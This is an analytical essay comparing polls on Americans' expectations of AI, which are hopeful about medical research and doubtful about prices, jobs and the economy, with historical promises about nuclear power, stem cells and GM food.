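Politicians promise national strength more often than any other benefit, but it received the fewest positive answers. Republicans were no more hopeful than Democrats about competition with China, despite President Trump's talk of AI dominance. The wording may have confused people, though, because someone who thinks AI will intensify the rivalry could call that a negative impact and still expect the United States to win.

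Expecting AI to help medical research doesn't make people favour AI as a whole. In the spring, only 17% of adults expected AI's overall impact on the country to be positive. Even if all of them also expected it to help medical research, about 40% of adults must have expected the medical benefit but not an overall one.

Some of them may fear what powerful science will bring, so believing Dario Amodei's promises about biology could make them more worried. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits. But 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes, compared with 52% who expected valuable ones.

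### The missing question about prices

No American poll appears to have asked directly whether AI will make goods cheaper, although Sam Altman has promised this since 2021. Annenberg's question about household utility costs is a poor substitute, because AI could make clothes and software cheaper while its demand for electricity pushes up power bills. Someone might therefore believe Altman's promise and still give Annenberg a negative answer. A quarter of respondents were also unsure about utility costs, which suggests that many had never considered how AI might affect those costs.

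The question about the economy has the opposite problem, because it covers jobs, growth and the stock market as well as prices. Many people probably had prices in mind, since CBS News reported in autumn 2025 that Americans judged the economy mainly by prices. But nobody knows how many of the 38% who expected AI to harm the economy were thinking of prices and how many were thinking of their jobs.

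Few people seem to expect cheaper goods for any reason. According to Verasight's *As 2026 began, most weren't confident income or savings would keep up* (2026), 12% of adults expected everyday goods to become cheaper during the year and 64% expected them to become more expensive. The question wasn't about AI, but anyone who thought AI was about to lower prices should have been among the 12%, unless they expected something else to raise prices more. However, Altman and Musk are usually talking about the next decade or two, so people could believe them and still expect groceries to cost more in 2026.

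### Wanting a benefit and expecting it

People do want the cheap goods they are promised. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Participants read a description of AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, then judged possible reasons for developing it. Most considered both curing diseases (83%) and faster economic growth (70%) good reasons.

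Later in the survey, the same people considered AI far beyond human ability. 66% thought "creating abundance and eliminating scarcity" was a good reason to build it, and 58% thought the same of "ending disease, aging, and death". The most ambitious promise of cheap goods therefore appealed to more people than the most ambitious medical promise. Some may have found an end to death frightening, or too far-fetched to be a reason to build AI.

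Cures led growth by 13 points when people judged what was worth having. In the Annenberg survey, where people said what they expected, medical research led the economy by 38 points. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording and answer scales, but it suggests that Americans want prosperity nearly as much as cures and mostly doubt that AI will bring it.

Cures lead by more when people have to choose. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, for a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48%. Helping people with disabilities followed with 36%, and technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%. Lower prices were not among these four.

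Anthropic has an interest in this result because the company promises cures and sells AI to medical businesses, though it also published unflattering findings, including how few people trust AI companies. YouGov's fieldwork and the large sample reduce the margin of error to 0.6 points, but they can't correct for a list that happens to favour one answer. The 48% also comes from a ranking, so it doesn't show how many people hope for cures at all or how many expect them.

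The same survey found that 64% worried about job losses. People could tick as many as 20 fears but only three hopes, so this figure doesn't show that fear of unemployment is more widespread than hope for cures. Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two numbers.

### From the laboratory to the patient

People are less confident about AI in the doctor's office than in medical research. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), based on the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, found that people were split on whether AI would make patients healthier. Twice as many were uncomfortable as comfortable with their own doctor using it for tasks such as diagnosis. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar split on health care in March. The table shows these results alongside those from Bryson Gillette and Annenberg.

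| What people judged | Date | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases as a reason to develop AI | Autumn 2025 | 83% | 8% |
| AI's impact on medical research and discoveries | February–March 2026 | 57% | 16% |
| More good or more harm in health care | March 2026 | 43% | 45% |
| Better or worse health for patients | June 2026 | 37% | 36% |
| Their own doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment | June 2026 | 30% | 60% |

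Answer options account for part of the decline, as they also affect the five general polls that Roser compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In the Pew Research Center's question on patients' health, 26% said that AI would not make much difference. Quinnipiac University reported no middle option for health care, which should have raised both the favourable and unfavourable shares, but the favourable share was 14 points lower than in Annenberg's question about research. Most of that drop probably comes from the change of subject from research to health care.

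People who are uncomfortable with AI in the doctor's office may still believe it will help produce cures. A patient can expect AI to discover a drug and still want a human to decide whether she should take it. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both a human and AI, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. A governor who promises faster chest scans would therefore do well to mention that a radiologist will still be involved.

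Whether people accept AI also depends on the task. Yam and colleagues found that 78% were open to AI translating for patients, with or without a human checking the result. But 46% wanted it to have no part in decisions on insurance claims, and only 5% were willing to let it make them alone. About half thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while about three in ten thought it could improve access to care.

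### Growth without jobs

Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports the first results of a monthly index from Axios and the polling company CivicScience, based on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults in October. The index combines six measures and scored 41.8 out of 100 overall. Positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, while negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

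The result for growth seems to contradict Annenberg's finding that twice as many people expected AI to harm the economy as to help it. The surveys were seven months apart and drew their samples differently, but the difference in wording may be enough to explain the gap. Someone who expects AI to bring higher output, job losses and higher bills would agree that it speeds up growth but still call it bad for the economy. If so, company heads who promise growth are telling people something many already believe and don't find reassuring.

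Berkowitz describes the gap between growth and jobs as one between AI's collective and individual effects. That is doubtful, because the number of jobs in the country is as collective as its growth rate. People are less gloomy when pollsters ask them about themselves. In the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. Quinnipiac University found in March that 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

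People may say AI is good for them because a chatbot saves them an hour a week, without expecting to share in an economic boom. Many seem unsure of even this modest benefit. Only 34% told ABC News and its partners that there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of human extinction. But the 34% leaves out anyone who thought the benefit was merely likely. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the familiar combination of optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs.

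### Believing the promise and distrusting the company

Few people trust those who make the promises. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broadly similar attitudes toward the leaders of AI companies: 24% trusted them, including 21% who had only "some" trust, and 45% had no trust in them at all.

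People can distrust a company even when they believe it has the goals it claims. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve. Seventy-one percent said scientific and medical advances, 78% said more power for themselves, and 78% said replacing human workers. At least 49% must therefore have said both medical advances and more power. These people don't need to hear again that the industry wants to cure cancer, because they already believe it wants medical advances as well as power.

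This helps explain why people could believe Amodei's investor video and Altman's White House remark and still feel little goodwill toward the industry. It also limits what we can learn about cures from the low trust figures. Largely the same speakers promise medical breakthroughs and cheap goods, so distrust of them should weaken belief in both promises.

### Why medicine is the exception

People's strong hope for medical research needs more explaining than their gloom about prices. In Annenberg's results, utility costs fall near the middle of the 13 areas, between the creative arts and mental health. The gap between medical research and utility costs also appears in every group Annenberg reported, as these shares of people expecting a positive impact show.

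| Group | Medical research | The economy | Utility costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not used AI in the past month | 31% | 8% | 8% |
| Had used it many times or almost daily | 72% | 28% | 18% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 16% | 10% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Democrats | 57% | 13% | 11% |
| Republicans | 57% | 25% | 15% |

Everyday experience gives people good reason to doubt any promise of lower prices. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 92% of Americans thought petrol prices were rising where they lived, 87% said so of groceries and 75% of housing. For each, no more than 3% thought prices were falling. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the political polling firm Blue Rose Research, argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat from a rigged system. That is an overstatement, at least for utility bills, because 62% of the people in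 Annenberg's spring survey did not say that AI would have a negative impact on those bills.

Bills can't be the whole explanation either. Among Democrats, 45% expected a negative impact on utility costs, compared with 31% of Republicans, and their bills probably don't differ that much. People were also about as pessimistic about the creative arts, though rising prices give them no particular reason to be. Grocery prices also don't explain why people expect so much from medical research.

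Repetition could explain the hope for cures if people had heard about them far more often than about cheap goods. Frequent users of AI, who had also heard the most about it, were the most hopeful about medicine. But young adults, who had heard more about AI than any other age group, were 20 points less likely than people over 65 to expect a positive impact on medical research. This is weak evidence, because hearing about AI does not necessarily mean hearing about cures. Still, the promise of cheap goods is several years older than Amodei's essay, and the president has repeated the promise of national dominance. If repetition were enough, more people should expect those benefits too.

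The pattern fits better with how plausible people find each promise. CBS News (2025) found in March that 62% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at analysing data, while only 23% said the same of medical diagnosis, and 23% of financial and economic decisions. The later polls show similar differences between research, health care and the economy. People can also see how a machine that searches data might find a drug. To believe in cheap goods, they have to accept both that AI will lower companies' costs and that companies will pass on the savings.

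Implausibility may explain why people reject these promises, but it doesn't explain why 38% expected AI to have a negative impact on the economy and 38% expected the same for electricity prices. Someone who merely doubts that AI can run an economy well or make electricity cheaper should expect it to leave both much as they are, and would naturally answer neither positive nor negative.

Trust in medicine is not a very convincing explanation. If people extended their trust in doctors to AI, they would be hopeful about AI in hospitals as well as in laboratories, and they are not. Trust in American medicine was also falling before these polls. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. People may trust scientists who look for cures more than the hospitals and insurers that deliver them,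 and the preference for independent experts in Anthropic's survey is consistent with this. Testing this would require asking the same people about scientists, hospitals and AI.

The last possibility is that people judge a promise by who will gain from it. When a researcher finds a cure, patients benefit even if a company makes a fortune from it. A company that replaces its staff with software may keep the savings. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 5% of adults said the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Forty-seven percent said those people or organisations did not, up from 37% a year earlier, and 46% did not know enough to say. Unlike plausibility, this explanation can account for why people expect harm, since a powerful tool is worse for them than a useless one if the people who control it have different interests.

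Income differences in the Pew Research Center's survey support this explanation. Among upper-income adults, 55% thought AI would improve patients' health and 26% thought AI would make it worse. Among lower-income adults, 25% expected better health and 41% worse. People who struggle to pay for care may assume that the improvements will go to others, or that they will get a chatbot while richer patients see a doctor. However, richer people also tend to have more education and may know more about what AI can do. In the ABC News poll, by contrast, similar majorities at every income level, and 54% overall, saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality.

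The polls therefore rule out some simple explanations. Experience of prices doesn't explain the optimism about medical research, and general trust in medicine doesn't explain why people aren't as optimistic about AI in hospitals. But the polls can't show whether people believe a promise because it seems plausible or because they expect to gain from it, since medical research fits both explanations. It uses what people think AI is good at, and its benefits seem likely to reach ordinary people. A promise that fit only one would be more informative, such as AI helping a company set the highest price each customer will pay. Many people probably believe AI can do this, but few would expect to gain from it.

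### Cures and prosperity in other countries

British people also like the idea of medical AI. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in late 2022 about specific uses of AI. They found that 88% thought using AI to assess cancer risk from scans was beneficial. More than half also worried about relying too heavily on it instead of on professional judgment, much as Americans want a human to check the scan. Respondents were asked whether the use was beneficial, not whether it would make patients healthier, so the 88% should be compared with the 83% of Americans who called curing disease a good reason to develop AI, not with the 37% who expected better health.

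The gap between medicine and the economy shrinks when people are asked about their own health. For its *AI Monitor* in spring 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries what AI would improve over the next three to five years. On average, 38% said their health and 36% said their country's economy. The question's wording and short time frame could explain why health scored only slightly higher, since few people who expect AI to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease expect to need it themselves within five years.

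Countries differed much more in their general view of AI. In the same survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Many Chinese adults have seen their incomes multiply along with new technology, which may make them more likely to believe a promise of prosperity. News coverage and trust in government also differ between these countries. Some of the 44-point difference between China and the United States is due to sampling, because educated city dwellers were overrepresented in the online samples in China and Indonesia.

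## Earlier promises: cheap nuclear power, stem-cell cures and modified food

Most promises about AI are too recent to show how people will react if those promises fail, but three older cases give some idea. An American official predicted that electricity would become almost free, campaigners in California promised cures from stem cells, and the makers of genetically modified (GM) crops promised to help feed the world. We can compare each promise with the news coverage, the polls and the results, although nobody followed the same people from the promise to the disappointment.

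### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that their children could expect electricity at home "too cheap to meter". In the same passage, he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives "as disease yields".

Strauss set no deadline for cheap electricity. His phrase "15 short years" seems to refer to the progress made since scientists discovered fission, the splitting of atoms, in the late 1930s. The version in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, taken from the next day's *New York Times*, puts the cheap electricity before the 15 years, so a reader could easily mistake the phrase for a delivery date. The newspaper's headline was "Abundant Power From Atom Seen".

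People have argued for decades about whether Strauss meant fission, which powers ordinary nuclear plants, or fusion, the joining of atoms. His defenders, including an industry association in 1980, held that he meant fusion but could not say so because the government's fusion programme was secret. If so, the builders of fission plants have been held to a promise about a different technology. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock finds little to support this. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he secretly meant fusion, and the speech was about fission. A few days later, radio journalists asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he replied that the day might be "close at hand". When he first spoke publicly about fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

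The phrase spread through the press more than through the industry. William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at *The New York Times*, featured it in articles and a book. Electricity companies disliked it. The president of one in Cleveland called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel made up a hypothetical 20% of the bill, free fuel would cut the bill by only a fifth, because customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain prices to customers.

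Strauss said that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions and that he was making his as a private person, a distinction few people remember. James Ramey, a later member of the commission, thought nobody had taken the prediction very seriously. He may have been right about his colleagues, but no well-known poll from the time measured whether the public believed it.

### How nuclear power's image changed

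William Gamson and Andre Modigliani wrote the classic study of what happened next, *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They examined television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, focusing on moments when nuclear power was in the news. They sorted the material into "packages", each built around a central frame.

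Until the late 1960s the progress frame had almost no competition. Journalists knew that atoms could destroy cities, but they treated that as a military matter and expected civilian nuclear power to bring prosperity. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters also argued that nuclear power would free the country from foreign oil. By then opponents had frames of their own. In one, companies put profits before safety without being accountable to anyone. In another, which Gamson and Modigliani called "runaway", people had started something they could no longer control. Other opponents called nuclear power a bad investment.

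After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the media framed nuclear power mainly as a matter of public accountability and as a runaway technology, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants.

Public support for nuclear power also fell. In a 1975 Harris poll, 63% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19% opposed it. After Three Mile Island, support and opposition were nearly equal. After Chernobyl, 78% opposed new plants in a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

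Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side and influence each other. They did not claim that the new frames turned people against nuclear power. People make sense of an issue using the frames the media offer, their own experience and what they hear from friends.

Comparing Three Mile Island with an earlier accident gives a rough way to separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage. In October 1966, some of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The press took little notice, partly because an accident didn't fit the story of progress, and public support survived. Fuel also melted at Three Mile Island, but that accident led the news for days and support fell. Coverage seems to have mattered, but the accidents were not equally serious. More than 100,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island,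 and they would have known that something had gone wrong even without the press coverage.

Fear of the bomb may also have affected attitudes to nuclear power stations, regardless of how journalists covered them. Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, ran two survey experiments with a total of about 1,900 Americans. Views of the two technologies were correlated, and persuasive information about either one changed opinions of the other. Baron and Herzog suggest that attitudes to weapons may drive attitudes to energy. If that was already true in 1954, the reputation of the nuclear power Strauss was promoting depended partly on fear of the bomb, which he couldn't change.

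The promise of cheap nuclear power failed for reasons that had little to do with public opinion. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. Lanouette's *Nuclear Power in America* describes companies in four states abandoning plants within a year in the mid-1980s. Even the industry's successes were slow and expensive. The Shoreham plant in New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion to finish and never went into commercial operation, and Diablo Canyon in California took 17 years and $5.6 billion. A paper from the French research institute Ifri argues that economics explains the industry's troubles better than politics does, and cites a 2001 Energy Department report that supports this view. But economics and politics are hard to separate fully, because protests and new safety rules delayed construction, which added to interest costs.

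### Mazur's count of news stories

Gamson and Modigliani focused on the content of media coverage, but the American sociologist Allan Mazur argued in 1981 that the amount might matter more. He studied disputes over nuclear power and the fluoridation of drinking water, and noticed that opposition rose when coverage rose. He concluded that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias", using "conservative" to mean cautious.

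On this view, even balanced or favourable reporting can hurt a technology. Someone who skims a dozen stories about a reactor will remember that people argued about it, but not who won each argument. If she can't judge the risk herself and has little to gain, saying no looks like the safer choice, even if she doesn't trust the critics or know who they are.

Mazur's evidence was indirect. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur gauged public reaction by measures such as the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters, then compared these with the amount of coverage. But demonstrators are only part of the public. A large demonstration is also news, so protest can just as easily lead to coverage as result from it, and an accident leads to both.

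Researchers cited the hypothesis for more than 20 years before Gutteling tested it by examining media content and public reactions in a single study. His data, from an international project on biotechnology, did not support it. France also fits the hypothesis poorly. It relies on nuclear power more than any other country, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan put the risks of France's own 58 reactors in the news, but opposition there rose only briefly.

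Mazur returned to the idea, "quantity of coverage theory", in a chapter of a later book on technical controversies. The theory also fits the first year of ChatGPT, when coverage of AI and concern about it both rose steeply, but other explanations fit that timing equally well. The modified-food dispute provides a better test because coverage and opinion differed from country to country.

### Cures on the California ballot

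Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in the laboratory in 1998. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so in principle they could replace the insulin-producing cells a diabetic has lost or repair a damaged spinal cord. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed.

In November 2004, Californians voted on Proposition 71, which would let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and set up an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to spend it. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign. The measure named cancer, diabetes, heart disease, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal injuries, and referred to more than 70 other diseases and injuries. Its supporters also promised that the programme would pay for itself.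 An economic study for the campaign estimated that the state would gain between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion in tax revenue and lower health costs.

Famous patients and politicians repeated the promise. Advertisements featured the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, the paralysed star of *Superman*, who died three weeks before the vote. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed the measure, breaking with the president, a fellow Republican. John Edwards, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said that people like Reeve would get up from their wheelchairs and walk if John Kerry won the White House. Some researchers knew the promise was exaggerated. Most specialists thought Alzheimer's an unlikely target for stem cells, and when *The Washington Post* asked Ronald McKay, a government stem-cell scientist, why so many people expected a cure for it,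 he replied that people "need a fairy tale".

The measure passed with 59% of the vote. Its supporters had spent tens of millions of dollars and its opponents a small fraction of that, but the result doesn't show how many people the advertisements persuaded. Many Californians disliked Bush's restrictions anyway, and people could vote to fund the research without believing that everyone would be cured.

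*Framing Science* (2003), by the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet with Dominique Brossard and Adrianne Kroepsch, traced coverage of stem-cell research in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1975 to 2001. Coverage peaked in 2001, when stem cells had become a political fight in Washington, rather than when the science first succeeded. Nisbet's *The Competition for Worldviews* (2005) used national surveys to examine whether following the issue changed people's minds. Religious and ideological values were the main influence on support. People who were more aware of the issue were somewhat more supportive, but the difference was smaller among those whose values gave them a reason to object, as Zaller's theory predicts.

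These surveys can't prove that news coverage raised support, but they count against the simple explanation that campaigners promised cures and the public believed them. Two people could find the same Michael J. Fox advertisement equally moving and still disagree about stem-cell research because one of them thinks an embryo has the rights of a child.

Lawsuits held up most of the money until 2007, and research progressed slowly. In 2011 the California agency agreed to lend $25 million for the first trial of embryonic stem cells in people with spinal injuries. Geron, the company running it, dropped the trial a few months later to save money, and another company eventually resumed the work. In 2018 a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation, *Lofty promises, limited results*, found that none of the research the agency had funded had yet led to a federally approved treatment.

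Klein returned to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 14, which asked for another $5.5 billion. Supporters cited 92 clinical trials and more than 2,900 medical discoveries. One of the successful treatments gave working immune systems to dozens of children born without them, but it used the children's own blood stem cells, not the embryonic cells at the centre of the 2004 debate. The state's budget analysts reported that the research had so far earned the treasury roughly $350,000 from inventions. That is about one cent for every $100 the voters had approved in 2004, though it leaves out taxes and any savings on health care.

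Proposition 14 passed with 51%, eight points below the 2004 vote. There were several possible reasons for the drop besides the missing cures. The new request was larger, the state was in a pandemic and a recession, and Barack Obama had lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, which removed one of the best reasons for California to pay. Meanwhile, Americans had become more comfortable with the research itself. Gallup found that the share who considered research on embryonic stem cells morally acceptable rose from 52% in 2002 to 64% in 2007, and it has mostly stayed near or above 60% since.

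The promise of stem-cell cures may yet come partly true. In June 2025, more than 20 years after the first campaign, the company Vertex reported that ten of twelve patients with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after they received cells grown from embryonic stem cells.

### Why Europe and America parted over modified food

Companies presented GM crops as the start of a "second green revolution", a phrase Bauer and Gaskell use in *Biotechnology* for the hopes of the early years. The first had multiplied harvests in poor countries from the 1960s. In the second half of the 1990s, American farmers planted millions of acres of modified seed with little public objection. In Europe, shops were removing products with modified ingredients from their shelves by 1999.

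Many scientists and politicians blamed the European press. George Gaskell, Martin Bauer, John Durant and Nicholas Allum tested that explanation in *Worlds Apart?*, which *Science* published in July 1999. They compared a 1996 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries with a 1997 American survey. They also compared European and American newspaper coverage from 1984 to 1996.

Public attitudes to genetically modified food did not simply follow the tone of newspaper coverage. European newspapers carried more stories about food biotechnology than *The Washington Post* did, and those stories were generally more positive, even as Europeans were becoming more hostile, according to The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*. Priest (2004), in *Biotechnology, media and public opinion across national boundaries*, found leading American and European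 newspapers quite similar on the subject. If coverage alone had set attitudes, Europeans should have been at least as favourable as Americans.

Ignorance doesn't explain the difference either. Americans knew less of the textbook science than Europeans and were still more supportive. FoodNavigator's *US takes the biscuit* (2003) reports on a later survey by the economist Jayson Lusk, in which French consumers firmly believed they knew a lot about modified food. They did about as well as the English and the Americans on true-or-false questions, and none of the three groups did very well. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*, more than a fifth of the British public thought that modified tomatoes contained genes and ordinary ones did not. Someone who believes this has a reason to be afraid, but correcting the mistake would not necessarily make them trust the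 people selling the tomatoes.

Trust fits the evidence better. Europeans trusted their regulators less than Americans did, with good reason. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that infected beef was the most likely source of a new, fatal human brain disease. That autumn, ships brought American soya to Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could no longer tell which kind they were eating.

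How trust affects support is less clear. Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003), in *The "trust gap" hypothesis*, found that trust in any single institution predicted support only weakly, as did knowledge and education. The gaps between people's trust in different institutions better predicted which countries were favourable. Suppose two people both rate their trust in the food regulator at six out of ten, but one rates environmental campaigners at three and the other rates them at eight. When the regulator and the campaigners disagree, the first person will probably side with the regulator and the second with the campaigners. However, the comparison covers only a few countries, and those with similar trust gaps may have been alike in other ways.

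American acceptance may also have been weaker than it looked. The Cultural Cognition Project argues that ordinary Americans have no real opinion on modified food. They eat huge amounts of it without knowing, and their answers to pollsters are mostly a reaction to being asked. If so, the difference between the continents was that Europeans had made up their minds about modified food and most Americans had never had to.

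### The British press in 1999

Britain provides the strongest case that newspapers influenced attitudes toward modified food. Durant and Lindsey (2000) studied coverage from January to June 1999 for *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for Parliament. On 12 February, *The Guardian* published a letter from scientists supporting Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had claimed, before publishing his work, that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The story stayed on the front pages for more than a week. When Tony Blair said he was happy to eat modified food, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while *The Daily Telegraph* reported that he "gives his blessing to GM foods".

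The newspapers differed according to whether they had decided to campaign, not whether they were tabloids or broadsheets. Before February, about a third of the articles in the campaigning papers were commentary, compared with none in the others. Political reporters wrote far more of the news stories than science reporters, who never accounted for more than 15%. But Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have started these campaigns without an angry readership. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing for sales and picked a cause that their readers already cared about. In January, before the controversy intensified, a quarter of the articles on modified food also mentioned BSE. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the press and the public drove each other on.

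Their account of the earlier years also counts against Mazur's explanation, because a large number of stories did not frighten the British public. Biotechnology received a fairly high level of mostly positive coverage in Britain from 1973 to 1996, and the public was fairly supportive throughout. Shoppers bought tomato paste that was clearly labelled as modified. Gaskell and his colleagues had leaned towards Mazur's explanation in 1999, suggesting that the quantity of headlines had made Europeans suspicious, but Gutteling's later test did not support it.

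A comparison between European countries also makes the British newspapers look less important. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports a survey of 16,082 people in late 1999. Among people with a clear view, 53% opposed modified food in both Britain and the European Union as a whole. Opposition was higher in France and Denmark (65% each) and Greece (81%), and lower in the Netherlands (25%). The British ranked eighth from the bottom of 15 countries in overall support for biotechnology in 1996, and seventh after the loudest press campaign in Europe. The Greeks fell from eleventh to last, and Gaskell mentions an intensive national campaign there, with supermarket boycotts. So campaigns may well matter, but a hostile press was not necessary for opposition and did not produce an unusual amount of it in Britain.

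The size of the change in Gaskell's figures depends on who is counted. He defined opponents as people who thought an application was useless, risky and morally unacceptable and should not be encouraged. Supporters thought it was useful and morally acceptable and should be encouraged, whether or not they thought it was risky. His percentages leave out everyone who gave another combination of answers or skipped a question.

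| Application | Opponents among people with a clear view, 1996 → 1999 | Opponents among everyone | Supporters among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified food | 39% → 53% | 20% → 24% | 32% → 21% |
| Modified crops | 21% → 34% | 12% → 15% | 46% → 30% |
| Medicines made with modified bacteria | 9% → 13% | 6% → 6% | 59% → 43% |
| Genetic tests for disease | 7% → 8% | 4% → 5% | 62% → 50% |

The 14-point rise in opposition to modified food shrinks to four points when all respondents are included. Europeans mostly moved from support to something short of full opposition. Support for medicines also fell, perhaps because doubts about food had spread or because a change in the survey produced fewer consistent answers. But few people turned against medical uses, just as Americans who are pessimistic about AI now make an exception for medical research.

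Gaskell thinks the food itself offered too little. People accepted risks when they saw a large benefit, as with insulin for diabetics, but the first modified foods had no obvious benefit for the person eating them. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* makes the same point about products that mainly helped their manufacturers. The promise to feed the poor also didn't impress shoppers who had plenty of food. Even among supporters, half agreed that modified food threatened the natural order.

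Supermarket chains withdrew modified ingredients mainly to keep up with competitors, but people in British focus groups took the withdrawal as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe without being told.

### What the failed promises cost

None of the three technologies lost the public for good.

| | Nuclear power | Stem cells | Modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Electricity almost free | Cures for dozens of diseases | A second green revolution |
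| Result | Expensive plants, many of them cancelled | Few treatments after 16 years | Large harvests, little visible benefit to shoppers |
| Later attitude to the technology | Majority against new US plants in the 1980s, majority in favour of nuclear energy in 2025 | Acceptance of the research rose | European reluctance fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019 |
| Later attitude to the promisers | Critics still quote Strauss against the industry | New money approved by 51%, after 59% in 2004 | European regulators distrusted, largely because of BSE |

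Public opinion turned against nuclear power most sharply after accidents, and people told pollsters about danger more than about their bills, so disappointment over prices is a poor explanation for the loss of support. Support has since returned, although reactors are still expensive. Gallup found 61% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2025, close to the highest level it has recorded. In *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power*, Bullock and Courtel link the renewed interest to the search for reliable power without fossil fuels. That need seems to have influenced opinion more than the broken promise of cheap electricity. Bullock and Courtel also note that Democrats remain harder to convince.

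The promise damaged the nuclear industry's reputation, although the industry never liked it. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the industry's main trade association, complained that Strauss's words had "plagued" nuclear power since the early days. But critics may quote the phrase because they already dislike nuclear power, in which case it gives them something to quote without changing anyone's mind.

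Europeans have also softened towards modified food. The figures in the table, from *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, come from different surveys and may not be strictly comparable. Europeans' doubts about modified food never extended to all of biotechnology. In 2010, 53% expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next 20 years and 20% expected them to make it worse, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. The University of Warwick's *Public not to blame for tech gap with US* (2006) reports that Europeans were about as optimistic as Americans about computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but not about nuclear energy, so a general distaste for technology can't explain their reaction to modified food.

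These cases are famous partly because the promises failed, which could make promising look more dangerous than it is. Engineers also promised that computers would become cheap, but that promise is rarely quoted because it came true. National polls can also easily miss disappointment. People with Parkinson's disease who voted for Proposition 71 may feel betrayed, but there are too few of them to move an average. Voters who have already formed a clear opinion of a technology may also explain away its failures, as participants did in the experiments on modified food and carbon nanotubes.

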